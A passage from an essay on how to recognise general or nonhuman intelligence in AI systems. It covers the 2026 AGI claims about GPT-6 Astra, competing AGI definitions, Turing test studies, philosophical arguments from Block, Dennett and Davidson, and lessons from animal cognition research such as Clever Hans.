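# Recognising nonhuman intelligence in AI systems, and what oversight loses without an agreed way to do it

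## What it means to recognise an intelligence that is not human

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are both broad and strong. Researchers have not agreed on a definition or on how to tell whether a given system qualifies. Most proposals compare the system with people, which is awkward because AI systems learn differently, fail at different things and may have abilities that no person has. Philosophers and people who study animals have long asked how to recognise intelligence in something so unlike us. The question now matters in practice because companies and governments act on the answers.

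In September 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman did not say which definition he meant. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

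Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI. He had made a similar claim in March, based on an informal test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had proposed that an AI would count as AGI if it could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang accepted that definition, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* On an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His September post did not mention Fridman's test, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang, who sells the chips, has a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly does, but that doesn't make his claim false.

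The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, responded on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It wrote that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Years earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had announced a new legal structure for OpenAI in *The OpenAI Mission*, where they defined AGI as automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra would have had difficulty meeting that standard, since OpenAI reported that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office workflows.

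### Four inferences

A verdict like Huang's rests on four inferences. Someone sees a system do something and infers how well it performs under stated conditions. They then infer its competence, meaning what it is able to do, from that performance. They infer general intelligence from a number of competences, and finally infer from general intelligence that somebody should release the system, restrict it or pay for it.

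Performance means how well a system does on a task under the conditions of the test, such as 80% on an algebra paper in one hour without a calculator. People tend to drop the conditions when they retell the result. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model did it, but Halperin had to spend the time "babysitting it for three hours". A video of the finished playlists would be accurate but would leave out the supervision. Another condition is the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another that preserved its earlier reasoning. It also matters which system did the work. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes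 existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society notes that Astra cannot necessarily do everything that several systems have shown between them.

Competence is what a system can do under ideal conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. A fluent French speaker who takes a listening exam beside a building site loses marks because of the noise but is no less competent. The noise is an auxiliary factor, something outside the tested ability that lowers the score. For an AI system, a memory limit or a confusing answer format can have the same effect. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability until someone has worked hard to get the system's best performance. Specialists call this work elicitation.

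High scores can also mislead. The machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects that developers can raise a system's performance with large amounts of tailored data (summarised in Fletcher and Khan, *Pathways to AGI*, 2026). The system then does well on the tasks its developers prepared it for but may do badly on similar ones. The two kinds of error still differ somewhat, because one clean success shows that a system can do a task at least once, while a long run of failures may only show that nobody has found the right set-up.

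Most of the public argument is about whether general intelligence can be inferred from separate competences. That inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability its makers say it measures. A spelling test has high construct validity for spelling and very little for literary judgement. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but testers can't assume the same of a machine. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but 41.4% on office workflows, and there is no obvious way to average such uneven results.

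Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, interviewed several people who disagree on this point. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived some years ago. Predicting the next word of a text takes grammar and extensive knowledge of the world, so a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. That inference would fail in humans, because people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Joscha Bach, another long-standing AGI researcher, is unpersuaded and thinks a truly intelligent system would not need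 to consume the entire internet first.

These disagreements are about what counts as intelligence, not about scores. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes the same observation in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* about the debate over the 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4, where the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. More testing of the same kind would not have done much to resolve that disagreement.

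Deciding whether a system counts as AGI can have commercial consequences. For some years Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's models stopped at AGI, and the 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, as Kahn recounts. A profit threshold has little to do with what a system can do. It also gives the parties reasons to postpone a declaration or keep the definition vague, as Fletcher and Khan point out. Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggers anything in the contract. Aguilera Briones wants every proposed definition to include an audit of who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that verdict and who may revise the criterion.

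Some decisions about AI systems don't require agreement on whether a model is generally intelligent. OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety testing without having to settle whether it was AGI. The company judged that the model's hacking skills could reach the "critical" level of its own safety framework, which covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Deciding this way helps oversight, but it works only for dangers that someone has thought to list and test for, and it relies more heavily on inferring competence from performance.

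### Seeing too much and seeing too little

Anthropomorphism means crediting a system with human abilities or traits without sufficient evidence. Some users of Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed mostly hard-coded rules, made this mistake when they believed it understood them. Anthropocentrism means judging a system by human standards without justification, and so overlooking abilities that differ from ours. For example, an examiner who tested bats only on their eyesight would never discover echolocation. Trying to avoid one of these mistakes can easily lead to the other.

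Both can enter through the human baseline, the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task, such as the median time that 200 adults need to get through a maze. If the question is whether a system could take over a radiologist's work, radiologists are the right comparison, and using them is not anthropocentric. Problems start when people use a human baseline without examining whether it suits the question. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) criticises the media for repeatedly grading AI systems with IQ tests and college entrance exams as if the differences between people and machines did not matter. Even ordinary words can change meaning between the two. It makes sense to talk of adding memory to a computer but not to a person, so a definition of intelligence that relies on "memory" may describe two different things.

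### Where the terms came from

Researchers disagreed about what "intelligence" means before they disagreed about AGI. Aguilera Briones reports that a survey some two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions from the technical literature. A workable definition for judging AI systems is the ability to reach goals or learn skills across varied situations. It combines two research traditions, one concerned with how widely an agent can achieve its goals and the other with how well it learns.

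Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology, but hardly anyone noticed. Gubrud was thinking about international security, and defined the term to cover systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes this definition in a short survey.

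The term caught on when it was coined a second time. Ben Goertzel and other researchers, who had held on to the goal of building thinking machines through the lean 1990s, were preparing a book and wanted a name to distinguish this goal from narrow, single-task programs. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, dates the book project to 2001 and the choice of name to 2002. It adds that the group learned of the 1997 paper only around 2005, when a stranger said in an online discussion that he had used the term first.

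Goertzel's definition required a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Legg later dropped self-understanding and required an agent to be able to do the kinds of cognitive things people typically do. Kahn objects that this version does not specify which things or which people.

Proposed tests of machine intelligence also multiplied. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and handle office politics. The AGI Society's catalogue starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and includes the "coffee test" (enter a stranger's home and make coffee), an employment test and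 the Lovelace Test, which requires a creation that the system's designers cannot explain. Other tests try to avoid using humans as the standard, such as one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments and can accommodate agents of very different speed and ability.

One of the newer entries is a list of ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do, so at least part of the list goes beyond the ordinary human level. Astra had not yet been tested directly on some of the abilities in the society's catalogue when Huang made his announcement.

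### What companies and researchers mean by AGI now

OpenAI still has the best-known definition, in its 2018 charter. The table sets it beside several others.

| Proposer | What the system must do | Compared with whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Unspecified | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, company definition | Be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Unspecified | Fletcher and Khan |
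| Google DeepMind researchers, 2026 | Reach at least the median in each of ten cognitive faculties | A representative sample of adults with at least secondary education | Kahn |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Match human performance at all tasks | Unspecified | Fletcher and Khan |
| Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues | Match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of an educated person | A well-educated adult | Kahn |
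| Ben Mann, Anthropic ("transformative AI") | Get hired, without revealing that it is an AI, for half of all jobs weighted by money | Whoever else an employer might hire | Fletcher and Khan |

Requiring a system to do "most" tasks is very different from requiring it to do "all" of them. The demand also depends heavily on the meaning of "humans", which Fletcher and Khan say could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or humanity as a whole. A system that did most paid desk work but could not learn a new board game might meet OpenAI's definition but not the DeepMind researchers' definition. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, would not count the desk work as evidence either way until he knew how much training it had taken.

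Aguilera Briones ran this kind of comparison on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or skill acquisition, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the individual results deserve little weight now. The disagreement between them is more informative, and it arises because the definitions measure different quantities.

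Around 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap examined a long dispute over the meaning of "probability". According to Chen, he concluded that the parties were talking about two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. "General intelligence" may likewise turn out to be three separate concepts, economic usefulness, breadth of cognition and speed of learning. If so, "is it AGI?" has no single answer, though the narrower questions may each have one.

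### Consciousness and moral status

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who use the term AGI today really mean superintelligence, or else want to know whether the system has a soul or is conscious. Intelligence, as an ability to reach goals or learn skills, concerns what a system can do, which is a separate question from whether it is conscious or has moral status. A conscious creature or system has experiences, so there is something it feels like to be it. One with moral status has interests that count for their own sake. A system could in principle do everything intelligence requires and feel nothing, while a newborn baby feels pain but would fail nearly every test in the AGI Society's catalogue. Many philosophers tie moral status to the capacity to suffer, and on that view a system of low intelligence that suffered would have some moral status, while a brilliant one with no experiences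 would have none. Others tie it to having preferences or acting for reasons, which would bring it closer to intelligence and might not require consciousness. Whether these properties tend to occur together in machines is an open question that capability tests do not answer.

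## What behaviour alone can show

The oldest well-known proposal for recognising intelligence in a machine relies entirely on what the machine types. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought settling the question from the ordinary use of its words would amount to running an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version researchers mostly use now, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

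In Turing's imitation game, players communicate by typing, so a machine isn't disadvantaged by its appearance or voice, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined respondent waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a slow and slightly wrong answer would help a machine pass as human, since quick and perfect arithmetic would reveal it as a machine.

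Turing saw that his imitation game put machines at a disadvantage, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this a very strong objection, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine manages to play the game well anyway. The test was therefore meant to count in favour of machines that pass, without ruling out thinking in those that fail. This seriously limits its use for recognising an unfamiliar kind of intelligence, which is likely to fail.

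### A model that passed

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the three-party Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at once. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a replication with longer conversations.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four answering questions. The interrogator chatted with a person and a system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person, so a system that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games. Some models received only background about the game and a brief instruction to seem human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows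 internet culture and uses slang. The study included the old chatbot Eliza to check that interrogators could identify a weak system.

| AI system | Persona | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
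| Eliza | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

GPT-4.5 was the same model with and without the persona, so it had the same abilities in algebra or planning. Yet it failed to pass for human without the persona and beat real people with it, so passing for human is not necessary for intelligence. Bergen's interpretation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how.

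Passing isn't sufficient either, as the transcripts show. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often justified their verdicts by a typo or the flow of the chat. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some interrogators even picked Eliza because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that a witness wins by behaving as the interrogator expects a person to, and unlike what the interrogator expects of AI, which is how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are.

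"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues against the view that the models won by simple tricks, since a winning system has to seem more human than half the real people it is compared with. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 imitates people well, but it doesn't show that the model is intelligent. In a five-minute conversation, a good actor might be more convincing as a surgeon than most surgeons, without being able to operate.

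### The lookup table

Better judges would help, but the philosopher Ned Block thought the trouble went deeper. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, began with the judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style or accept a mindless one that flatters them. He therefore took them out. On his improved definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent system might have reasons to keep quiet. This is about as good as a purely behavioural definition gets, and Block argued that it still fails:

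1. A typed conversation of limited length, say an hour, can contain only so many characters, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. In principle, programmers could go through all of them and store every one in which one party's replies are sensible throughout.
3. A machine could then search the store for a conversation that begins exactly like the one it is in, and type the next line.
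4. Whatever anyone typed, this machine would reply sensibly for the whole hour, so it has the capacity that the definition equates with intelligence.
5. But the machine only matches and copies strings. The programmers did all the thinking, and the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster.
6. A capacity for sensible replies therefore does not guarantee intelligence, and it matters what goes on inside the system.

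Block accepts that an intelligent system's internal workings can differ from ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds run on quite different engineering principles. Denying that they were intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". So a framework that follows Block has to rule out some mechanisms without requiring the human one. The lookup table should clearly be excluded, but there is no agreed list of the others.

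The usual reply is that no one could build a table that stores an answer to every plausible message. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. An old estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon puts the information in English at very roughly one bit per character, which gives about 2^300, or 10^90, plausible messages of that length. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, too few to store an answer to each possible first message. Any real system that copes with arbitrary messages must therefore be generalising, meaning that it produces answers it has not stored.

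The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, grants the point about size but calls it irrelevant, because Block needed only a conceivable case to refute a definition. That seems right. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be far smaller than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

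Behaviour can be evidence of intelligence even if it doesn't define it, and the evidence is stronger when less of the behaviour could have been retrieved from memory. Language models have memorised a lot, and critics often add that they can only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen. A reader replying to this claim on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* points out that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply when data have very many dimensions. If you measure the height of 1,000 people, the next person's height will almost certainly fall within the range. But if you take 1,000 unrelated measurements of each person, the next person will probably set a record on at least one. By that standard, nearly everything a language model does with new text is extrapolation, so the critics' objection does little to settle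 whether models are intelligent. It is more useful to check whether a model can solve problems whose answers it could not have stored.

### Prediction and interpretation

Daniel Dennett thought it was partly a mistake to look for something behind the behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to work from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it wants, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. People do this when they play against chess computers, because knowing the voltages wouldn't help them predict the next move, but assuming that the machine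 has noticed the threat to its queen does. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is no further hidden fact to discover.

He was writing about belief, but the idea also applies to intelligence, understood as the ability to reach goals, because this kind of prediction relies on the system being good at reaching them. The idea suits unfamiliar minds well because the system does not have to talk or resemble a person.

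The intentional stance also applies to too many things. On this view, a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is too cold. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a very simple case, but a useful framework would have to require that describing a system in terms of goals predicts things that a simpler description misses. A moth circling a lamp until it dies is easier to predict from a rule about steering by light than from its wants. The intentional stance would predict the behaviour of Block's table very well, if the table existed, so anyone who finds it absurd to credit the table with a mind has to add some condition about mechanism.

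Nonhuman systems pose a harder problem because the observer must guess their goals. In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. Someone who watched an expert program play this variant and thought it was ordinary chess would conclude that the program was hopeless. When an observer's predictions fail, the observer may have assumed the wrong goals or the system may not be intelligent, and the failure alone does not show which.

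Donald Davidson argued that a mind can be only so strange before we could no longer count it as a mind. His 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* concerns languages that we supposedly could never translate. Imagine a stranger who says "tock" whenever it rains. We take "tock" to mean rain only because we assume that the stranger is usually right about the weather. To interpret anyone, we have to start by assuming that most of what they believe is true and reasonable by our standards. If that assumption failed everywhere, we would have no translation and no grounds for thinking that the noises were speech. So any evidence that a language is wholly beyond interpretation is equally evidence that it is not a language. Davidson's argument allows for local failures, which we can recognise because we agree with the speaker about most other things.

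Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) against tying what exists too closely to what we could recognise. People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. If everyone were like that, the equations would still hold, and anyone who suspected that some truths were beyond human understanding would be right. Ordinary adults may likewise be unable to understand things that some other kind of mind could.

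Nagel has the stronger argument about what exists, but his reply doesn't help us recognise it, and Davidson's argument still has force there. A framework based on behaviour can certify only minds that we can at least partly interpret, so when it finds none, we should report only that these methods found none. Current language models learned from human writing, so they are far from Davidson's extreme case when they answer in English. The difficulty would be more pressing with AI agents that exchanged signals in their own code, and we might then also need evidence from their inner workings.

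### The argument that it has already happened

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argue that behaviour is already enough to establish general intelligence in current models. They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't require a brain-like design or anything that no individual person achieves, such as freedom from error or mastery of every field. People judge one another generally intelligent from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues want the same standard for machines.

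Johnson, who wrote up the article for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which the article doesn't require because very few people achieve it. According to the article, leading models had reached the expert level.

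The last step is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. General intelligence would explain the models' range of successes. The main rival explanation is that models merely recombine patterns from their training text, a view nicknamed "stochastic parrots". If so, we would expect them to fail on truly new problems.

Chen and colleagues answer a number of other objections, several of which Daily Nous and its readers quote:

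- **Models have no body.** Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio.
- **They don't set their own goals.** Neither would an oracle that gave accurate answers only when someone consulted it.
- **They make things up.** People have false memories and assert them with confidence.
- **They need far more examples than a child.** A chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year.

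The last of these works only if intelligence is a level of ability. Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills, and by that definition the ten-year master is less intelligent. The answer about false memories is right that errors don't disqualify a system. But a reader of Daily Nous notes that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where the limits of their knowledge are, while a model's mistakes are harder to foresee. Such a difference affects what the system can do, so it is fair to count it.

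### Two black boxes

The most direct objection to the argument is that it should not hold people and machines to the same standard. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, calls this a false symmetry between two black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds produce their behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. But engineers built language models, and we know they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci holds that this mechanism already explains what the models do, so there is no need to bring in intelligence. On this view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

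No machine could meet this standard, because every machine works by some mechanism. A machine would count as less intelligent the better its builders understood it, and people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience fully explained the brain. "Predicting text" describes what developers trained a model to do, but doesn't tell us what the model learned to compute in order to do it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

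Maudlin gives a stronger defence of the asymmetry. When another person solves a problem, part of our evidence is that they have a brain like ours and aren't looking up the answer on a phone, so it would be a mistake to call the asymmetry anthropocentric bias. Similarly, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but would be right to look more closely after learning that the shop was full of expert imitations.

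Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes the point exact. After a correct answer, the odds that a system understands the material are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(correct answer | understands) ÷ P(correct answer | does not understand).

In an invented example, anyone who understands the material gets a certain question right 90% of the time. A person who doesn't understand it has a 2% chance of getting it right, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the person understands by 45. A model that doesn't understand it has a 60% chance, because the question may have been in its training data, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The same answer is thirty times weaker as evidence of understanding when it comes from the model. If the examiner wrote the question that morning and the training text contained nothing like it, the model's 60% falls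 towards 2% and most of the difference disappears.

So Chen and colleagues can't infer equal evidence directly from equal behaviour, but they can support the inference by relying on fresh problems. Maudlin would not accept this. Asked whether any output alone could persuade him, he says no and cites the lookup table. But physics rules out such a machine, so it is a poor reason to dismiss evidence about existing ones.

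The other reply in *Nature*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, questions the successes themselves. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they share Chollet's worry that developers prepare models for the tests, and add that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs that contain people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody infers that pigeons can reason flexibly. In another study, language models often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings as human judges, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident verdicts.

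That study is good evidence of a difference, but the researchers found it by studying behaviour, varying the cases and looking at more of the output. The study therefore supports wider testing much more than abandoning behavioural evidence. The same critics discount the models' proofs of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure. That objection quickly became outdated, since the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's models took on in September, is one of the most famous in mathematics. Their complaint that models depend on people to set up and correct the work has held up better, as Halperin's three hours of supervision over some playlists suggests.

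A reader of Leiter Reports wonders what exactly has general intelligence, since GPT-4, GPT-5 and each of two separate chats with GPT-5 could count as the candidate. The question matters for the evidence. The AGI Society, for example, warned against crediting Astra with the combined achievements of several systems. Testers can address this by naming one model and its harness and running every test on that combination.

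The definition is harder to fix. The philosopher Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric to require motor control, which humans have. They need either a reason for leaving out part of the human range or a different standard. The blog post *Turing cycles* makes a related complaint that "human-level" intelligence is a tangle of abilities with no single level. Fresh problems can show, for one ability after another, that a model does more than retrieve stored answers. But before they looked at the behaviour, Chen and colleagues had to decide which abilities, and how many, make an intelligence general.

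## Lessons from testing animals and infants

Psychologists who study animals and babies usually don't need to decide which abilities make an intelligence general. They ask whether one kind of creature has a particular ability, such as counting, and then look for other explanations for its behaviour. Over more than a century, they have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities.

### A horse that could not count

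In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, tell the time and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. People suspected his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, of a hoax, but Hans could perform when von Osten was away. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real, according to computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

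In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes a simple control. He compared the horse's responses when the questioner knew the answer with its responses when the questioner did not. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
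|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time if he could still see the questioner, but only 6% of the time if he couldn't. He was responding to tiny movements that people didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could make Hans tap any number.

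Pfungst was also careful not to underrate the horse. A tired or frightened animal might fail at something it could normally do, so he alternated the two kinds of trial. The blinders can't explain the failures, since Hans answered well while wearing them whenever he could see the questioner. Earlier tests with smaller blinders seemed to show that he didn't need to see anyone, but in about a third of those trials nobody could tell whether he had peeked.

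Hans is a standard illustration of Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under the canon, nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Noticing that someone's head has moved takes a lower faculty than addition does, and it explains why Hans failed when he did. Morgan later added that the higher explanation is acceptable if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

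Morgan's canon is harder to apply to a language model, because it needs a ranking of mental faculties from lower to higher, and the usual ranking is based on people and animals. We would rank recalling a similar question from trillions of words of text below working out the answer, even though no person could recall anything from that much text.

### Gibbons, elephants and dogs

Researchers made the opposite mistake with gibbons. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* retells a story from a book by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which experimenters gave gibbons a thin stick to pull in an out-of-reach banana. Chimpanzees and some monkeys had managed this quickly, but the gibbons failed. They had a reputation for being backward until Benjamin Beck realised that their hook-like hands are excellent for swinging through trees but very bad for this kind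 of handling.

In experiments published in 1967, Beck tied food to strings and raised the ends off the table so that gibbons could grip them. All four gibbons solved the simplest problem, in under nine seconds on average. They also solved one in which they had to pull the food away from themselves and around a peg before they could reach it, though that took about a minute and a half.

The raised strings may not be the only reason Beck's gibbons succeeded. His task also used strings instead of a stick, the animals had gone at least 20 hours without food, and wild gibbons pull in vines to get at fruit. Beck's gibbons also pulled strings that had no food attached, so it isn't clear how much they understood.

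A memory test that Berkson ran on gibbons in 1962 helps isolate the effect of motivation. Berkson first found out which foods each gibbon preferred, then tested whether it could remember where an experimenter had put some food. After a 20-second delay, the gibbons chose correctly 80% of the time when the reward was raisins and less than half the time when it was celery. Much of what looked like forgetting was apparently due to low interest in the reward.

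Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, used a mirror to test whether elephants recognise themselves. In this test, researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether it uses the mirror to touch the mark. Two Asian elephants had previously failed with a fairly small mirror beyond the reach of their trunks. Plotnik and colleagues gave three others, at the Bronx Zoo, a mirror nearly two and a half metres square that they could touch and look behind. One of them, Happy, had a white cross on one side of her head and an invisible cross in similar paint on the other. During or just after her visits to the mirror, she touched on or near the white cross 12 times and never touched the invisible one.

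The other two elephants ignored their marks, and Happy ignored hers in every later test. The new mirror was larger and within reach, so the experiment can't show which change mattered, or whether Happy just differed from the two elephants that had failed with the earlier mirror. The failures are even harder to interpret. Elephants throw mud and dust over themselves, so they may not care about a bit of paint. Even among chimpanzees, fewer than half pass in some studies.

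In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail extended this kind of doubt to all nonhuman vertebrates, proposing as a null hypothesis that they do not differ in intelligence. If one species fails a test that another passes, the failing animal may not see the cue well, may be unable to make the movement or may not want the reward. Anyone who claims a real difference in intelligence has to rule out such causes first. The hypothesis is hard to believe of every vertebrate from goldfish to chimpanzees, but it is also nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always suggest another fault in the test. It is more useful as a testing habit, in which researchers name the suspected fault, change it and see whether the score changes.

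*Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, describes a test in which an experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the treat in the new place and then shows a dog the empty container. Dogs do badly at finding the treat, and researchers once concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracts them, and they succeed on several other tests of the same ability.

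Language models have had a similar problem with long sums. They process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token, so the digits of two long numbers may not line up. Voudouris and colleagues point out that splitting numbers into tokens from right to left can greatly improve a model's arithmetic. They also describe a counterpart to Clever Hans. Image-recognition networks that sometimes outscored people could fail completely after changes to a picture that no person would notice, because the networks relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

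### Mitchell's principles

Mitchell thinks that people who test AI should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals, which she also regards as "alien" intelligences. She proposes six principles:

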